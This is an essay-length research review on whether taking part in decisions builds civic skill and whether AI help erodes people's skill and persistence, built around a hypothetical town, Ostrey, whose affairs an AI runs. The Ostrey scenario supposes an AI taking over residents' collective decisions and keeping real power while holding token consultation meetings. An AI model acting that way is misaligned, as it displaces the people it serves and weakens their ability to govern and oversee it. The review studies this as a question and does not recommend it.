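Plenty of evidence shows that choosing can be a burden, but the effect of having more options depends on the conditions. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery. A display of 24 jams attracted more shoppers than a display of 6, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the small one. This well-known result doesn't generalise well. When Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was almost zero. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that large selections put people off in particular conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. Both conditions are common in public affairs, where few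 people have settled views on matters such as drainage budgets.

Painful choices are a heavier burden than ordinary ones. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed parents in the United States and France whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, felt more guilt and distress than the French parents, whose doctors had usually made it. In related experiments, people who had to make a tragic choice felt worse than people who had it made for them, yet they resented the idea of giving up the choice.

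Patients' preferences are similarly mixed. Wendy Levinson and colleagues questioned 2,765 American adults in 2002. They found that 96 per cent wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52 per cent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Many people would apparently accept something like Ostrey's arrangement, in which the AI listens, explains and decides, though patients, unlike people under that arrangement, can change doctors.

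Mary Steffel and Elanor Williams found that people are especially keen to delegate a decision when all the options are unattractive, partly because delegating spares them regret. Those are often the decisions that a town most needs its residents to be able to make. If an AI took over only what residents were happy to hand over, it would tend to take hard decisions, such as whose street gets the bypass, and leave them with pleasant ones, such as the colour of the bandstand.

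This is consistent with the experiments on decision rights, since people can want to hold a right but seldom want to use it. But the two findings have different consequences for the erosion claim, because merely holding a right takes no effort and people learn nothing from it.

### From a few weeks to a few generations

Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few weeks, and the longest follow-up covered only 42 months, so they could understate or overstate the long-term effects. Repeated shocks affected dogs for much longer than a single session did, so small losses of motivation might build up over a lifetime. But people also adapt, and someone who feels useless in the first year under the AI may have found a way to be useful by the fifth. Experiments on AI users directly test whether people persist less after receiving help, but they are also short.

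A small effect on individuals can also have a large effect on a town. Suppose that serving on Ostrey's council or fire crew takes a degree of public spirit that only 2 per cent of its residents have, or 400 people. If public spirit follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of choice on motivation, fewer than 200 people will still have enough. Most residents would hardly notice a change in themselves, but the town would lose more than half its volunteers. A similarly modest rise in public spirit would refill the posts. This calculation assumes that people don't influence one another, but many people volunteer because a neighbour asks them to.

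These experiments don't test what one generation teaches the next. The participants had grown up among people who earned a living, paid bills and argued about taxes, and they brought that upbringing into the laboratory. The infant monkeys are the main exception, but they are weak evidence about whether people could govern themselves.

Almost all of these studies also gave control to individual people or animals, over their own food, plants or visitors. Smith, Snow and Hilgeman (2025), in *Implementation and Sustainability of Autonomy Initiatives in Long-Term Care Settings*, a study of eight American nursing homes for veterans, observe that researchers have often neglected collective autonomy, in which residents make decisions together. A resident in Connecticut could water a plant without anyone else's agreement, but the people of Ostrey would have to agree on a road or a swimming pool. Those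 who lost a decision would still have to live alongside those who won it.

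## Experiments on whether taking part in decisions makes better citizens

Jason Brennan argued, against Mill, that active citizens may know more only because well-informed people are keener to take part. To test this, researchers have randomly chosen who takes part, or have studied courts and governments that happened to choose people almost at random. They then checked whether people given a vote, a meeting, a jury seat or a village budget cooperated more, learned more or took part in something else afterwards.

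### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Keeping shared rules is part of civic virtue, and voting for a rule may make people more likely to keep it. This is hard to test outside the laboratory, because a village that votes for a fair irrigation rule may simply contain more farmers who would have shared the water anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*.

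In an experiment at Brown University, 276 students in anonymous groups of four played a game in pairs by computer. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. Defecting therefore earned a player more points whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only about 7 per cent of the students were cooperating.

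Each group then voted on whether to impose a fine that would cut the score for defecting against a cooperator from 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating became the best reply to a partner who cooperated, but a student had to be about 94 per cent sure that the partner would cooperate before cooperating had the higher expected score.

After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how the others had voted. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, differing only in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

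In the next round, 72 per cent of students cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50 per cent in groups where the computer had imposed it. The gap arose partly because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. Among supporters alone, 82 per cent cooperated when the fine was chosen and 58 per cent when it was imposed. Students who had voted against the fine at first cooperated at nearly the same rate either way, 41 per cent when it was chosen and 42 per cent when it was imposed.

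Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted to adopt the fine than in groups that voted to reject it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 points to the fine itself, 14 to the group choosing it and 4 to differences in who was in the groups.

Students may have cooperated more after a vote only because they learned from the result that they were among friendly people. To check, the researchers ran more sessions in which they told students under an imposed fine that at least two of the four had voted for it. Of the fine's supporters, 62.5 per cent cooperated, well short of the 82 per cent who did so when the fine was chosen by vote. By this estimate, knowing about the other votes accounts for only about a fifth of the effect.

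*The Democracy Effect*, a follow-up, confirmed the result in the original data with a different statistical method. But it found no effect in a second experiment, where people worked on a task and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Voting may help most with rules that are worth following only if others follow them too. If Ostrey's residents voted for a hosepipe ban in a dry summer, more of them might obey it than if the AI had announced it. A vote would do less to make someone who works alone more diligent.

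The session took little more than half an hour, and the students were no better at governing themselves by the end. Dal Bó and colleagues think the result may apply to villages, firms and academic departments, but they are unsure whether it extends to a state. Also, a computer chose the imposed rule at random. People might respect a rule more if it came from an AI with a long record of being right, but the experiment didn't test this.

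### Twenty minutes a week in a factory

Pateman argued that people learn to take part in politics by taking part at work. Wu and Paluck (2020), in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, tested this in a Chinese textile factory with 65 work groups totaling 1,752 workers, nearly all women. Each morning began with a 20-minute meeting at which the supervisor lectured the group and wrote every worker's target on a whiteboard.

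Wu and Paluck randomly chose some of the groups to hold a different kind of meeting once a week for six weeks. In these meetings, the supervisor kept quiet, a research assistant invited the workers to discuss problems with their work, and each worker announced her own target. In the other groups, an assistant observed the usual lecture.

Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers who had done the talking agreed less with statements praising obedience to authority, averaging 3.87 on a six-point scale against 4.23 in the other groups. They were also less inclined to believe that people generally get what they deserve. They reported more interest in politics (4.06 against 3.80) and a slightly larger part in family and social life, including family decisions (4.54 against 4.41). They thought better of their own factory's managers, but saw more conflict between managers and workers in Chinese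 society as a whole. Wu adds in an abstract for a talk that the new meetings raised productivity by 10.6 per cent and that the gain lasted nine weeks after the meetings stopped. How often people spoke seemed to matter more than any information they exchanged.

Wu and Paluck repeated the experiment with 172 administrative staff at an American university, who were much less deferential to begin with. The meetings again reduced deference and belief in a just world. This time the researchers didn't ask about participation outside work, so the evidence that participation spreads to other areas of life comes only from the factory experiment.

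That evidence comes from workers' answers to a questionnaire. The research team that had encouraged them to speak their minds also collected the answers, which may have led some workers to overstate how bold they were at home. Wu and Paluck say that someone needs to observe the behaviour directly.

The workers also gained very little power. They set their own weekly targets, but the managers still ran the factory. By Pateman's definitions this was partial participation at most, yet it changed how people felt about authority in general. Ostrey's AI could hold similar meetings about the ring road and then choose the route itself. If the residents responded as the workers did, they would become less deferential, which might later help them ask for control of the town back, but they would not have learned how to plan a road.

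### What jury service does to voting

Jurors have real power over someone else's life, and they don't volunteer for it. Some trials end early, after the jury is seated, because the parties settle or the judge declares a mistrial, which seldom has anything to do with the jurors. Researchers can therefore run something close to an experiment by comparing jurors who deliberated with jurors whose trials ended before they could.

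*Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) studied one county in Washington State and found that jurors who reached a verdict in a criminal trial voted more often afterwards than jurors who did not reach one. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008) then collected court records for 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and parishes and matched about two-thirds of them to official voting records. For the typical juror, the voting records covered five years before the trial and five years after it.

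People who had voted in fewer than half of the elections before their jury service, and who then deliberated in a criminal case, voted more in later years than similar people whose trials had collapsed. The gain was about 4 percentage points for those who reached a verdict and 7 for those on juries that could not agree. Each extra charge the jury considered added about one point. Turnout didn't change among frequent voters or people who served on civil juries.

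A rise of 4 to 7 points over several years is a large effect for one jury trial, but the estimates are rough. The gain for jurors who reached a verdict passes only a lenient statistical test, which chance alone would pass about one time in ten. When Gastil and colleagues repeated the work in the county that includes Seattle, infrequent voters who deliberated also gained 4 or 5 points, but this result again passed only the lenient test. The three studies are more convincing together than separately, though the same team carried out all of them.

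*Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller, 2014) found that civil jurors as a whole voted no more after serving than before, although Tocqueville thought civil juries taught citizens the most. Voting did increase among those who sat on a jury of twelve or on one that had to be unanimous. American civil juries are often smaller, and a majority can often outvote the rest, so the benefit may depend on having to persuade every other juror.

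Turnout records also can't show whether jurors became fairer or more broad-minded, as Tocqueville and Mill hoped. Interviews with twelve jurors in the 2008 study offer a hint. Nine compared jury service with voting before the interviewer had mentioned civic duty, and all twelve said they would serve again. But they had agreed to be interviewed, so they were probably keener than most jurors.

### Paying people to vote, or making them

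Officials in ancient Athens drove citizens from the marketplace to the assembly with a rope soaked in red dye, which stained the clothes of anyone who dawdled. Modern supporters of compulsory voting sometimes argue that it educates people as well as raising turnout, because people who have to vote will find out what the choice is about.

Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008), in *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?*, tested this with 121 students at a Montreal college during Quebec's 2007 election. Each could earn $25 for completing two questionnaires about a month apart. About half also had to vote to get the money, and the province's election office checked whether they had voted.

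The researchers found little or no effect. In their fuller report, *The Paradox of Compulsory Voting* (Milner, Loewen and Hicks, 2007), students who had to vote answered 43 per cent of the political questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups discussed politics equally often. Those who had to vote followed the news a little more, on 2.4 days a week instead of 2.1.

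The experiment had too few students to rule out a gain of about one extra right answer in ten. But the comparison was slightly biased towards finding a gain, because the researchers dropped anyone in the paid-to-vote group whose vote couldn't be confirmed, and those students were probably less interested.

Victoria Shineman found the opposite in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2018). Shineman surveyed people before and after a city-wide election and intensively encouraged some of them to vote. Those people ended up significantly better informed about the campaign.

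The type of election may explain the disagreement. Shineman's was non-partisan, so voters couldn't rely on party labels and had to find out about the candidates. The Montreal students could follow a party label, and they got the same 25 dollars for voting whether or not they had learned about the parties. Paying people to vote gives them a reason to turn up, but it gives them a reason to learn only if they already care about choosing well and can't do it without effort.

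Comparisons between countries are no more conclusive. Sheppard (2015), in *Enforced compulsory voting results in more evenly distributed political knowledge*, argues that countries which enforce compulsory voting have better-informed citizens. But these countries differ in many other ways, and a review by the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government finds little evidence that compulsion makes people more informed or engaged. Milner and colleagues describe a study by Antoine Bilodeau and André Blais, who examined whether immigrants to New Zealand from Australia, where voting is compulsory, took more interest in politics or discussed it more than others. They found no evidence that compulsory voting had a lasting effect.

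### Giving voters more to decide

In many American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can use a ballot initiative to put a proposed law to a public vote. Voters then decide the question themselves instead of electing a representative to decide it. If making real decisions educates people, those who vote on taxes and schools every other year should know more about politics than people in states without initiatives.

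Daniel Smith and Caroline Tolbert argued in *Educated by Initiative* (2004) that voting on ballot initiatives makes people better citizens. Using national surveys, they linked frequent initiatives to higher turnout, more political knowledge and more confidence that government listens. Later researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Daniel Schlozman and Ian Yohai found in 2008 that the benefits were inconsistent. In 2015 Nicholas Seabrook, Joshua Dyck and Edward Lascher matched similar voters in states with and without initiatives, and found no relationship between initiatives and general political knowledge. They suggested that a long ballot might even leave people with less time and patience to learn how the rest of government works.

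The evidence from Switzerland supports Mill more. Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer reported in 2004 that citizens were better informed in cantons that gave them more rights to vote on laws and spending. But cantons have had generations to adopt or reject direct democracy, and citizens who were already interested in politics may have demanded those rights. Neither country assigned initiative rights at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from juries.

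A test of general knowledge may also understate how much voters learn from initiatives. A voter could learn a great deal about a proposed water bond and still be unable to name the Speaker of the House. Understanding the bond would be more useful for Ostrey.

### Village committees in Sierra Leone

The most ambitious experiment took place in rural Sierra Leone after its civil war, in villages where chiefs had long controlled most public business. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Casey, Glennerster and Miguel studied a programme of community-driven development, a popular form of aid in which donors give villages money and let them decide how to spend it. A lottery chose 118 of 236 villages. Each chosen village received a little under 5,000 dollars in grants, and outsiders visited for months to help it elect a committee, draw up a plan and carry it out. The rules required the villages to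 include women and young people. The organisers hoped that villagers who had learned by doing would go on running their affairs more openly.

After about four years, the chosen villages had better public facilities and more active local economies. Casey and colleagues then gave every village new opportunities to act together. For example, they offered vouchers for building materials that a village could use only if it raised some money of its own. Villages that had been through the programme were no better than the others at raising the money, made decisions in much the same way, and gave women no larger part in decisions.

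The researchers had committed in advance to a list of outcomes and tests. Without it, as they acknowledge in their 2011 working paper, they could have picked results from the same data to support either a glowing or a damning account of the programme, and both would have been wrong. Smaller studies of participation seldom had this protection, although Wu and Paluck also registered their plans beforehand.

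Casey, Glennerster and Miguel went back with Maarten Voors eleven years after the programme began. The gains in public facilities and trade had lasted, and this time they also found modest improvements in village institutions. These improvements were small for a programme designed to change how villages governed themselves.

The same four researchers also held a competition for infrastructure grants, described in *Skill versus Voice in Local Development*. In some villages they used a quick test to find residents who had the right skills but whom nobody had asked to help, and encouraged the village to put them in charge of its entry. These villages did far better than those that left the chief in control. The years of practice in participation gave no comparable advantage.

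That is encouraging for a town like Ostrey when it has only just handed over its affairs, because its former treasurers and fire chiefs would still live there. If the town were tested three generations later, there might be nobody with the skills.

### Why some practice worked and some did not

Real stakes, repetition, face-to-face discussion and visible results do not separate the successes from the failures. The villages in Sierra Leone had all four, since people met repeatedly, spent real money and could walk past what they had built, but they were among the failures. The experiment at Brown succeeded even though the students never met one another, played for a few dollars and voted once.

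In the jury records, Gastil and colleagues found no significant gain among alternate jurors, who sit through the trial in case somebody falls ill but take no part in the decision. This suggests that people learn from deciding rather than watching, though the estimate for alternates is too imprecise to show that they gained less than other jurors. Reaching a verdict seems unnecessary, since jurors on juries that failed to agree gained at least as much as those on juries that reached one. They had also argued for longer, an average of about nine hours, compared with three and a half. A single trial was apparently enough to produce a small effect.

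The evidence for discussion is stronger than for the other features. Jurors and factory workers talked to people they couldn't avoid, and both groups changed. The Montreal students could meet their obligation in a few minutes without talking to anyone, and they learned almost nothing. But Shineman's voters learned without such discussion, and the Sierra Leonean villagers discussed a great deal without a similar change.

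Whether people can use the practice afterwards may matter more. Jurors can vote in regular elections, and factory workers can take part in family decisions every week. In Sierra Leone the chiefs were still in charge when the grants ran out, so villagers had few occasions to use what they had learned. Wu and Paluck give a related explanation. They changed a meeting that workers already attended with people they knew, whereas aid programmes often create a new institution that nobody yet identifies with. If this is right, an AI that set up practice committees in Ostrey but kept the real decisions for itself would probably get results closer to those in Sierra Leone.

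The experiments also measured different outcomes, which explains part of the pattern. It is easier to get someone to tick a different box a month later, or to vote in one more election out of twenty, than to change who speaks at a village meeting. None of the successful experiments tested whether people became better at governing, which is the part of Mill's claim that matters most for Ostrey.

### From adding participation to taking it away

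Even if all these experiments had succeeded, they would have shown that people benefit from being given more to decide. That wouldn't establish the erosion claim, which predicts that taking decisions away harms people, because they might keep the abilities they had already learned.

In the jury study, frequent voters gained nothing from serving, perhaps because they already had the habit of voting. If so, abolishing juries might not harm them either, at least while they could still vote in elections. It might instead deprive infrequent voters of a useful push, or do the most harm to people who had not yet formed that habit. We can't tell from the study, because it compared people who deliberated with people who nearly did, and all of them lived in a country that kept holding trials and elections.

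The Brown experiment resembles taking away people's say, because every student voted and the computer then ignored some of the votes. Since there was no group that never had a vote, the gap between 82 and 58 per cent could mean that having a say makes people more cooperative, or that losing it makes them less so. Residents who remember Ostrey's council might react like the students whose votes the computer ignored, but their grandchildren, who never had a say, might not.

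Belgium has required its citizens to vote since 1893, but Flanders dropped the requirement for local elections from 2024, while Wallonia and Brussels kept it. This let researchers study directly what happens when people no longer have to take part. Dolan (2026) reports in *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds* that turnout in Flanders fell from about 92 per cent in 2018 to 63 per cent in 2024, while elsewhere it fell only from 87 to 84. Dieter Stiers and Shane Singh surveyed Belgians four times in 2024, starting with about 6,000 people and ending with 2,744. Interest in politics, political knowledge and people's confidence in their ability to take part followed the same trend in Flanders as in the rest of the country. Even people who said they had stopped voting showed no measurable decline in any of these.

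This counts against a simple version of the erosion claim, in which people lose interest as soon as they stop taking part. But the final survey came just after the first voluntary election, and everyone had been required to vote in national and European elections a few months earlier. Stiers warns that attitudes may change more slowly than behaviour. Hooghe and Stiers (2025) also found in *Abolishing Compulsory Voting* that political interest affected who stayed at home, as an earlier researcher had found in the Netherlands after 1971. People who had voted only because they had to may have had little engagement to lose. Flanders also ended the duty to vote but kept the right, so anyone who cared could still cast a vote that counted.

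In 2007 Denmark took away something closer to influence when it merged most of its municipalities, cutting their number from 271 to 98, so that many residents shared a council with far more people. David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew compared people in merged and unmerged municipalities before and after the reform. They found that larger municipalities made people less confident that they could understand local politics and take part in it. Their ability did not necessarily decline, and some of the loss of confidence may be realistic, because one person does have less influence in a bigger place. But confidence fell even though people kept their votes, councils and jobs, all of which Ostrey's AI would take away.

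## What studies of AI users show about skill and persistence

The Flemish voters who lost a duty and the Danish residents who lost some influence still did their own thinking. Many people now let chatbots do part of theirs, so researchers can test how well they manage once the chatbot is taken away. Nearly all of these studies concern individuals, who hand over schoolwork, programming, medical examinations or the running of their private lives.

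### Fifteen minutes with an AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 problems with fractions, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The researchers randomly gave 191 of them an AI assistant for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

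Participants could skip any problem. Their pay was the same however they did, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. These are the results for the final problems, which nobody had AI help with:

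| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the second experiment's difference in skipping. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the AI had no effect.

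The first experiment has a serious flaw. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the experiment compared a control group without its weakest members to an AI group that still had them.

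This could explain the AI group's lower score. If the group began with the same share of weak members, about 44 of them stayed in. If those weak members solved none of the last three problems and everyone else in the group did as well as the controls, the group's average would be about 56 per cent, almost exactly the reported figure, even if the AI harmed nobody. That is the worst case, but it means the first experiment proves very little by itself.

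In the second experiment, everyone tried three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers dropped only those who solved none of them or failed an attention check. The two groups lost similar shares of participants, about 12 and 13 per cent. The controls also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, so both groups had something taken away. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. Among people who solved all three easy problems, it was still 7 points, so 6 or 7 points is a better estimate of the effect on fractions than 17.

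Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and in each experiment the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the shortfall. The rest came from wrong answers. The results therefore suggest less skill as well as less effort, but the evidence about effort is weaker. A fair test of motivation would measure how hard people try when their effort matters, and in these experiments it made no difference. People who have just watched a machine do fractions instantly may reasonably decline to do three more by hand when they get no extra money for it.

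The control group had also just practised on a dozen problems, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The AI group may have done worse because it missed this practice, without losing any ability it had at the start.

After the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, 27 per cent said they had used it for hints or explanations, and 12 per cent said they had not used it. Those who got answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent, while those who got hints or explanations solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent. People chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues warn that the way they used it didn't necessarily cause the difference.

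The results for the people who ignored the AI show why the warning is needed. They had much the same practice as the controls, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against the controls' 77. Ignoring the AI would not have improved their fractions, so they were probably abler or keener from the start, although there were only 37 of them. The people who asked for answers may equally have been less able or less keen. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems, but those were too easy to reveal much.

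Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. The second idea resembles the revised theory of helplessness, in which animals have to learn that they have control. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

### Learning something new with help

Schools provide a more realistic test. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second with GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and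 gave students hints instead of answers.

Students who used GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent. Its students did about as well in the exam as the textbook group, so their higher practice scores didn't reflect extra learning.

The design's main weaknesses are its sample and its exams. All the students went to one school. Whole classes received the same treatment, so the experiment compared about fifty classes rather than 1,000 independent people. The exams covered what students had just practised, so they measured how much students learned from a session, not whether anybody forgot maths they already knew.

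A larger study suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial maths platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that were easier and harder to answer with AI, and students who worked with and without supervision. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. The study didn't assign students to use AI, so its conclusion depends on nothing else having changed for the affected problems at the same time.

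But people can also learn from AI help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Those who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who got none. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* concludes that AI mentoring can help students direct their own learning if the AI is not allowed to give them answers.

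In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a later quiz taken without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

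The typical programmer working without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer using AI. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted programmers learned by getting stuck and solving the problems themselves, much as Kant expected people to learn from a few falls.

Programmers who had the AI write or fix most of their code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain things averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. Each group had two to seven people, who chose their own way of working, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints.

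The session lasted about an hour, and the programmers had no reason to expect to need Trio again. The researchers had told them to work as fast as they could. A programmer whose job depended on Trio might have used the AI more carefully. Still, early trials showed that people found the AI hard to resist. In one, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter instructions.

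In another experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI remembered less of what they had produced than those who worked alone. Straight after the session, 48 per cent of those who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85 per cent of those who had worked alone. At a later test, 41 per cent of the AI users could recall nothing, compared with 4 per cent of those who had worked alone. The experiment had only 55 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Recalling a line is also a narrow test, since a good programmer may forget the wording of a program and still understand it.

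In a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants diagnosed a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Earlier access to AI didn't make anyone's answers worse, and it made those of less educated participants modestly better. But the questions concerned the problem they had just worked on, so a person could do well by remembering what the AI had said. The paper therefore does not describe the gain as learning.

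These results matter most for the children of Ostrey. The town's former treasurer already knows how to draw up a budget. But if people learn less about a task when something else does it for them, children who have never drawn up a budget won't learn how by receiving good ones.

### Doctors who had already learned

The best evidence about losing an established skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the video as they work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of later skill loss among doctors in only one study, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795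 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

If the AI caused this drop, experienced doctors became noticeably worse at an important task within months. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the drop may have come from differences between the patients in the two periods or from some other change at the clinics.

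A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Among the six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent with AI, then rose to 27.2 per cent without it. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

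The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the group was gaining ordinary experience throughout, which could have hidden a decline.

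Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Relying on AI may make doctors less watchful while they have it, and the effect may fade after they stop using it. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI, because it didn't improve their results while they used it.

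Both groups of doctors still did the examinations themselves, while software marked areas on the screen. In Ostrey, the AI would do the whole examination, so these studies may understate the effect of years without any practice.

Programmers also continue to work alongside AI, and they report both losses and gains. Participants in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they had less control over the design of their code, talked through problems with colleagues less, and more often lost track of what the code should do. But they solved hard problems on their own about as much as before. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9 per cent described work that had been out of their reach. That question asked only about gains, and neither survey tested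 skill. Still, the reports suggest that people can lose practice at one thing and use the time to learn another.

### Handing over personal decisions

Deciding how to live is very different from doing maths or writing code. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying such decisions in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. Each risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

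Some people asked what to say to a partner, apparently sent Claude's words unchanged, and came back for the next message. Others asked it to plan their finances or their medical treatment. A few told Claude they regretted sending its words, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs in about one conversation in 5,500 that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. They consider this a minimum, since most people with regrets would not return to report them.

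In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with a moderate or severe risk, but below-average approval where people had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, which would fit Tocqueville's belief that people want both to be free and to be led.

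This is good evidence that some people hand over personal decisions to AI, but only weak evidence of how doing so affects them. The researchers looked at single conversations and didn't follow anyone over time. Someone who asks an AI whether to shower or eat first may have become helpless by relying on it, or may have turned to it during a crisis that already made such choices difficult. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and outsiders can't examine the conversations.

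Heavy users mostly report that AI makes them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and on observations of them at home and at work. The most common experience was feeling more able to shape one's own life. A parent in Singapore had learned enough about autism to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees, and a German flight attendant had become a DJ.

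Many of the same people feared becoming dependent. An American who used AI to analyse data caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and thought, "You're getting dumb." Most of those who felt more capable had no plans to use AI less, and even its serious mistakes didn't deter them. They reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in other areas, and several felt powerless over what AI would do to society.

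The study included only people who used AI every day, so it left out anyone who had tried it, felt worse and stopped. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which makes chatbots, or for a consultancy. People can also feel capable without being so, which was already a problem for Pateman's evidence from workplaces. The parent who can now question clinicians has probably gained something real, but nobody tested what these users could do without AI.

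### From fractions to a town budget

It takes many steps to get from a person who skips a fraction problem to a town that can't govern itself. They include:

1. *People do worse at a task just after an AI has done it for them.* (Several randomised experiments support this, although the effect depends on the kind of help.)
2. *The loss lasts.* (The evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss.)
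3. *It grows with years of use.* (Nobody has followed the same people for long enough to know.)
4. *It affects skills people already have, as well as those they are learning.* (The Polish study supports this weakly, and the Norwegian one doesn't support it.)
5. *It spreads to tasks the AI never did.* (The experiments tested people on the same sort of task as before.)
6. *It spreads from private tasks to shared ones, such as chairing a meeting or accepting a lost vote.* (No study of AI users has tested this.)
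7. *It affects so many people that a town can't fill its offices, and they can't relearn in time.* (No study of AI users could show this.)

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the early steps, noting that experiments like Liu's and Shen and Tamkin's don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people benefited from AI help and showed no later decline.

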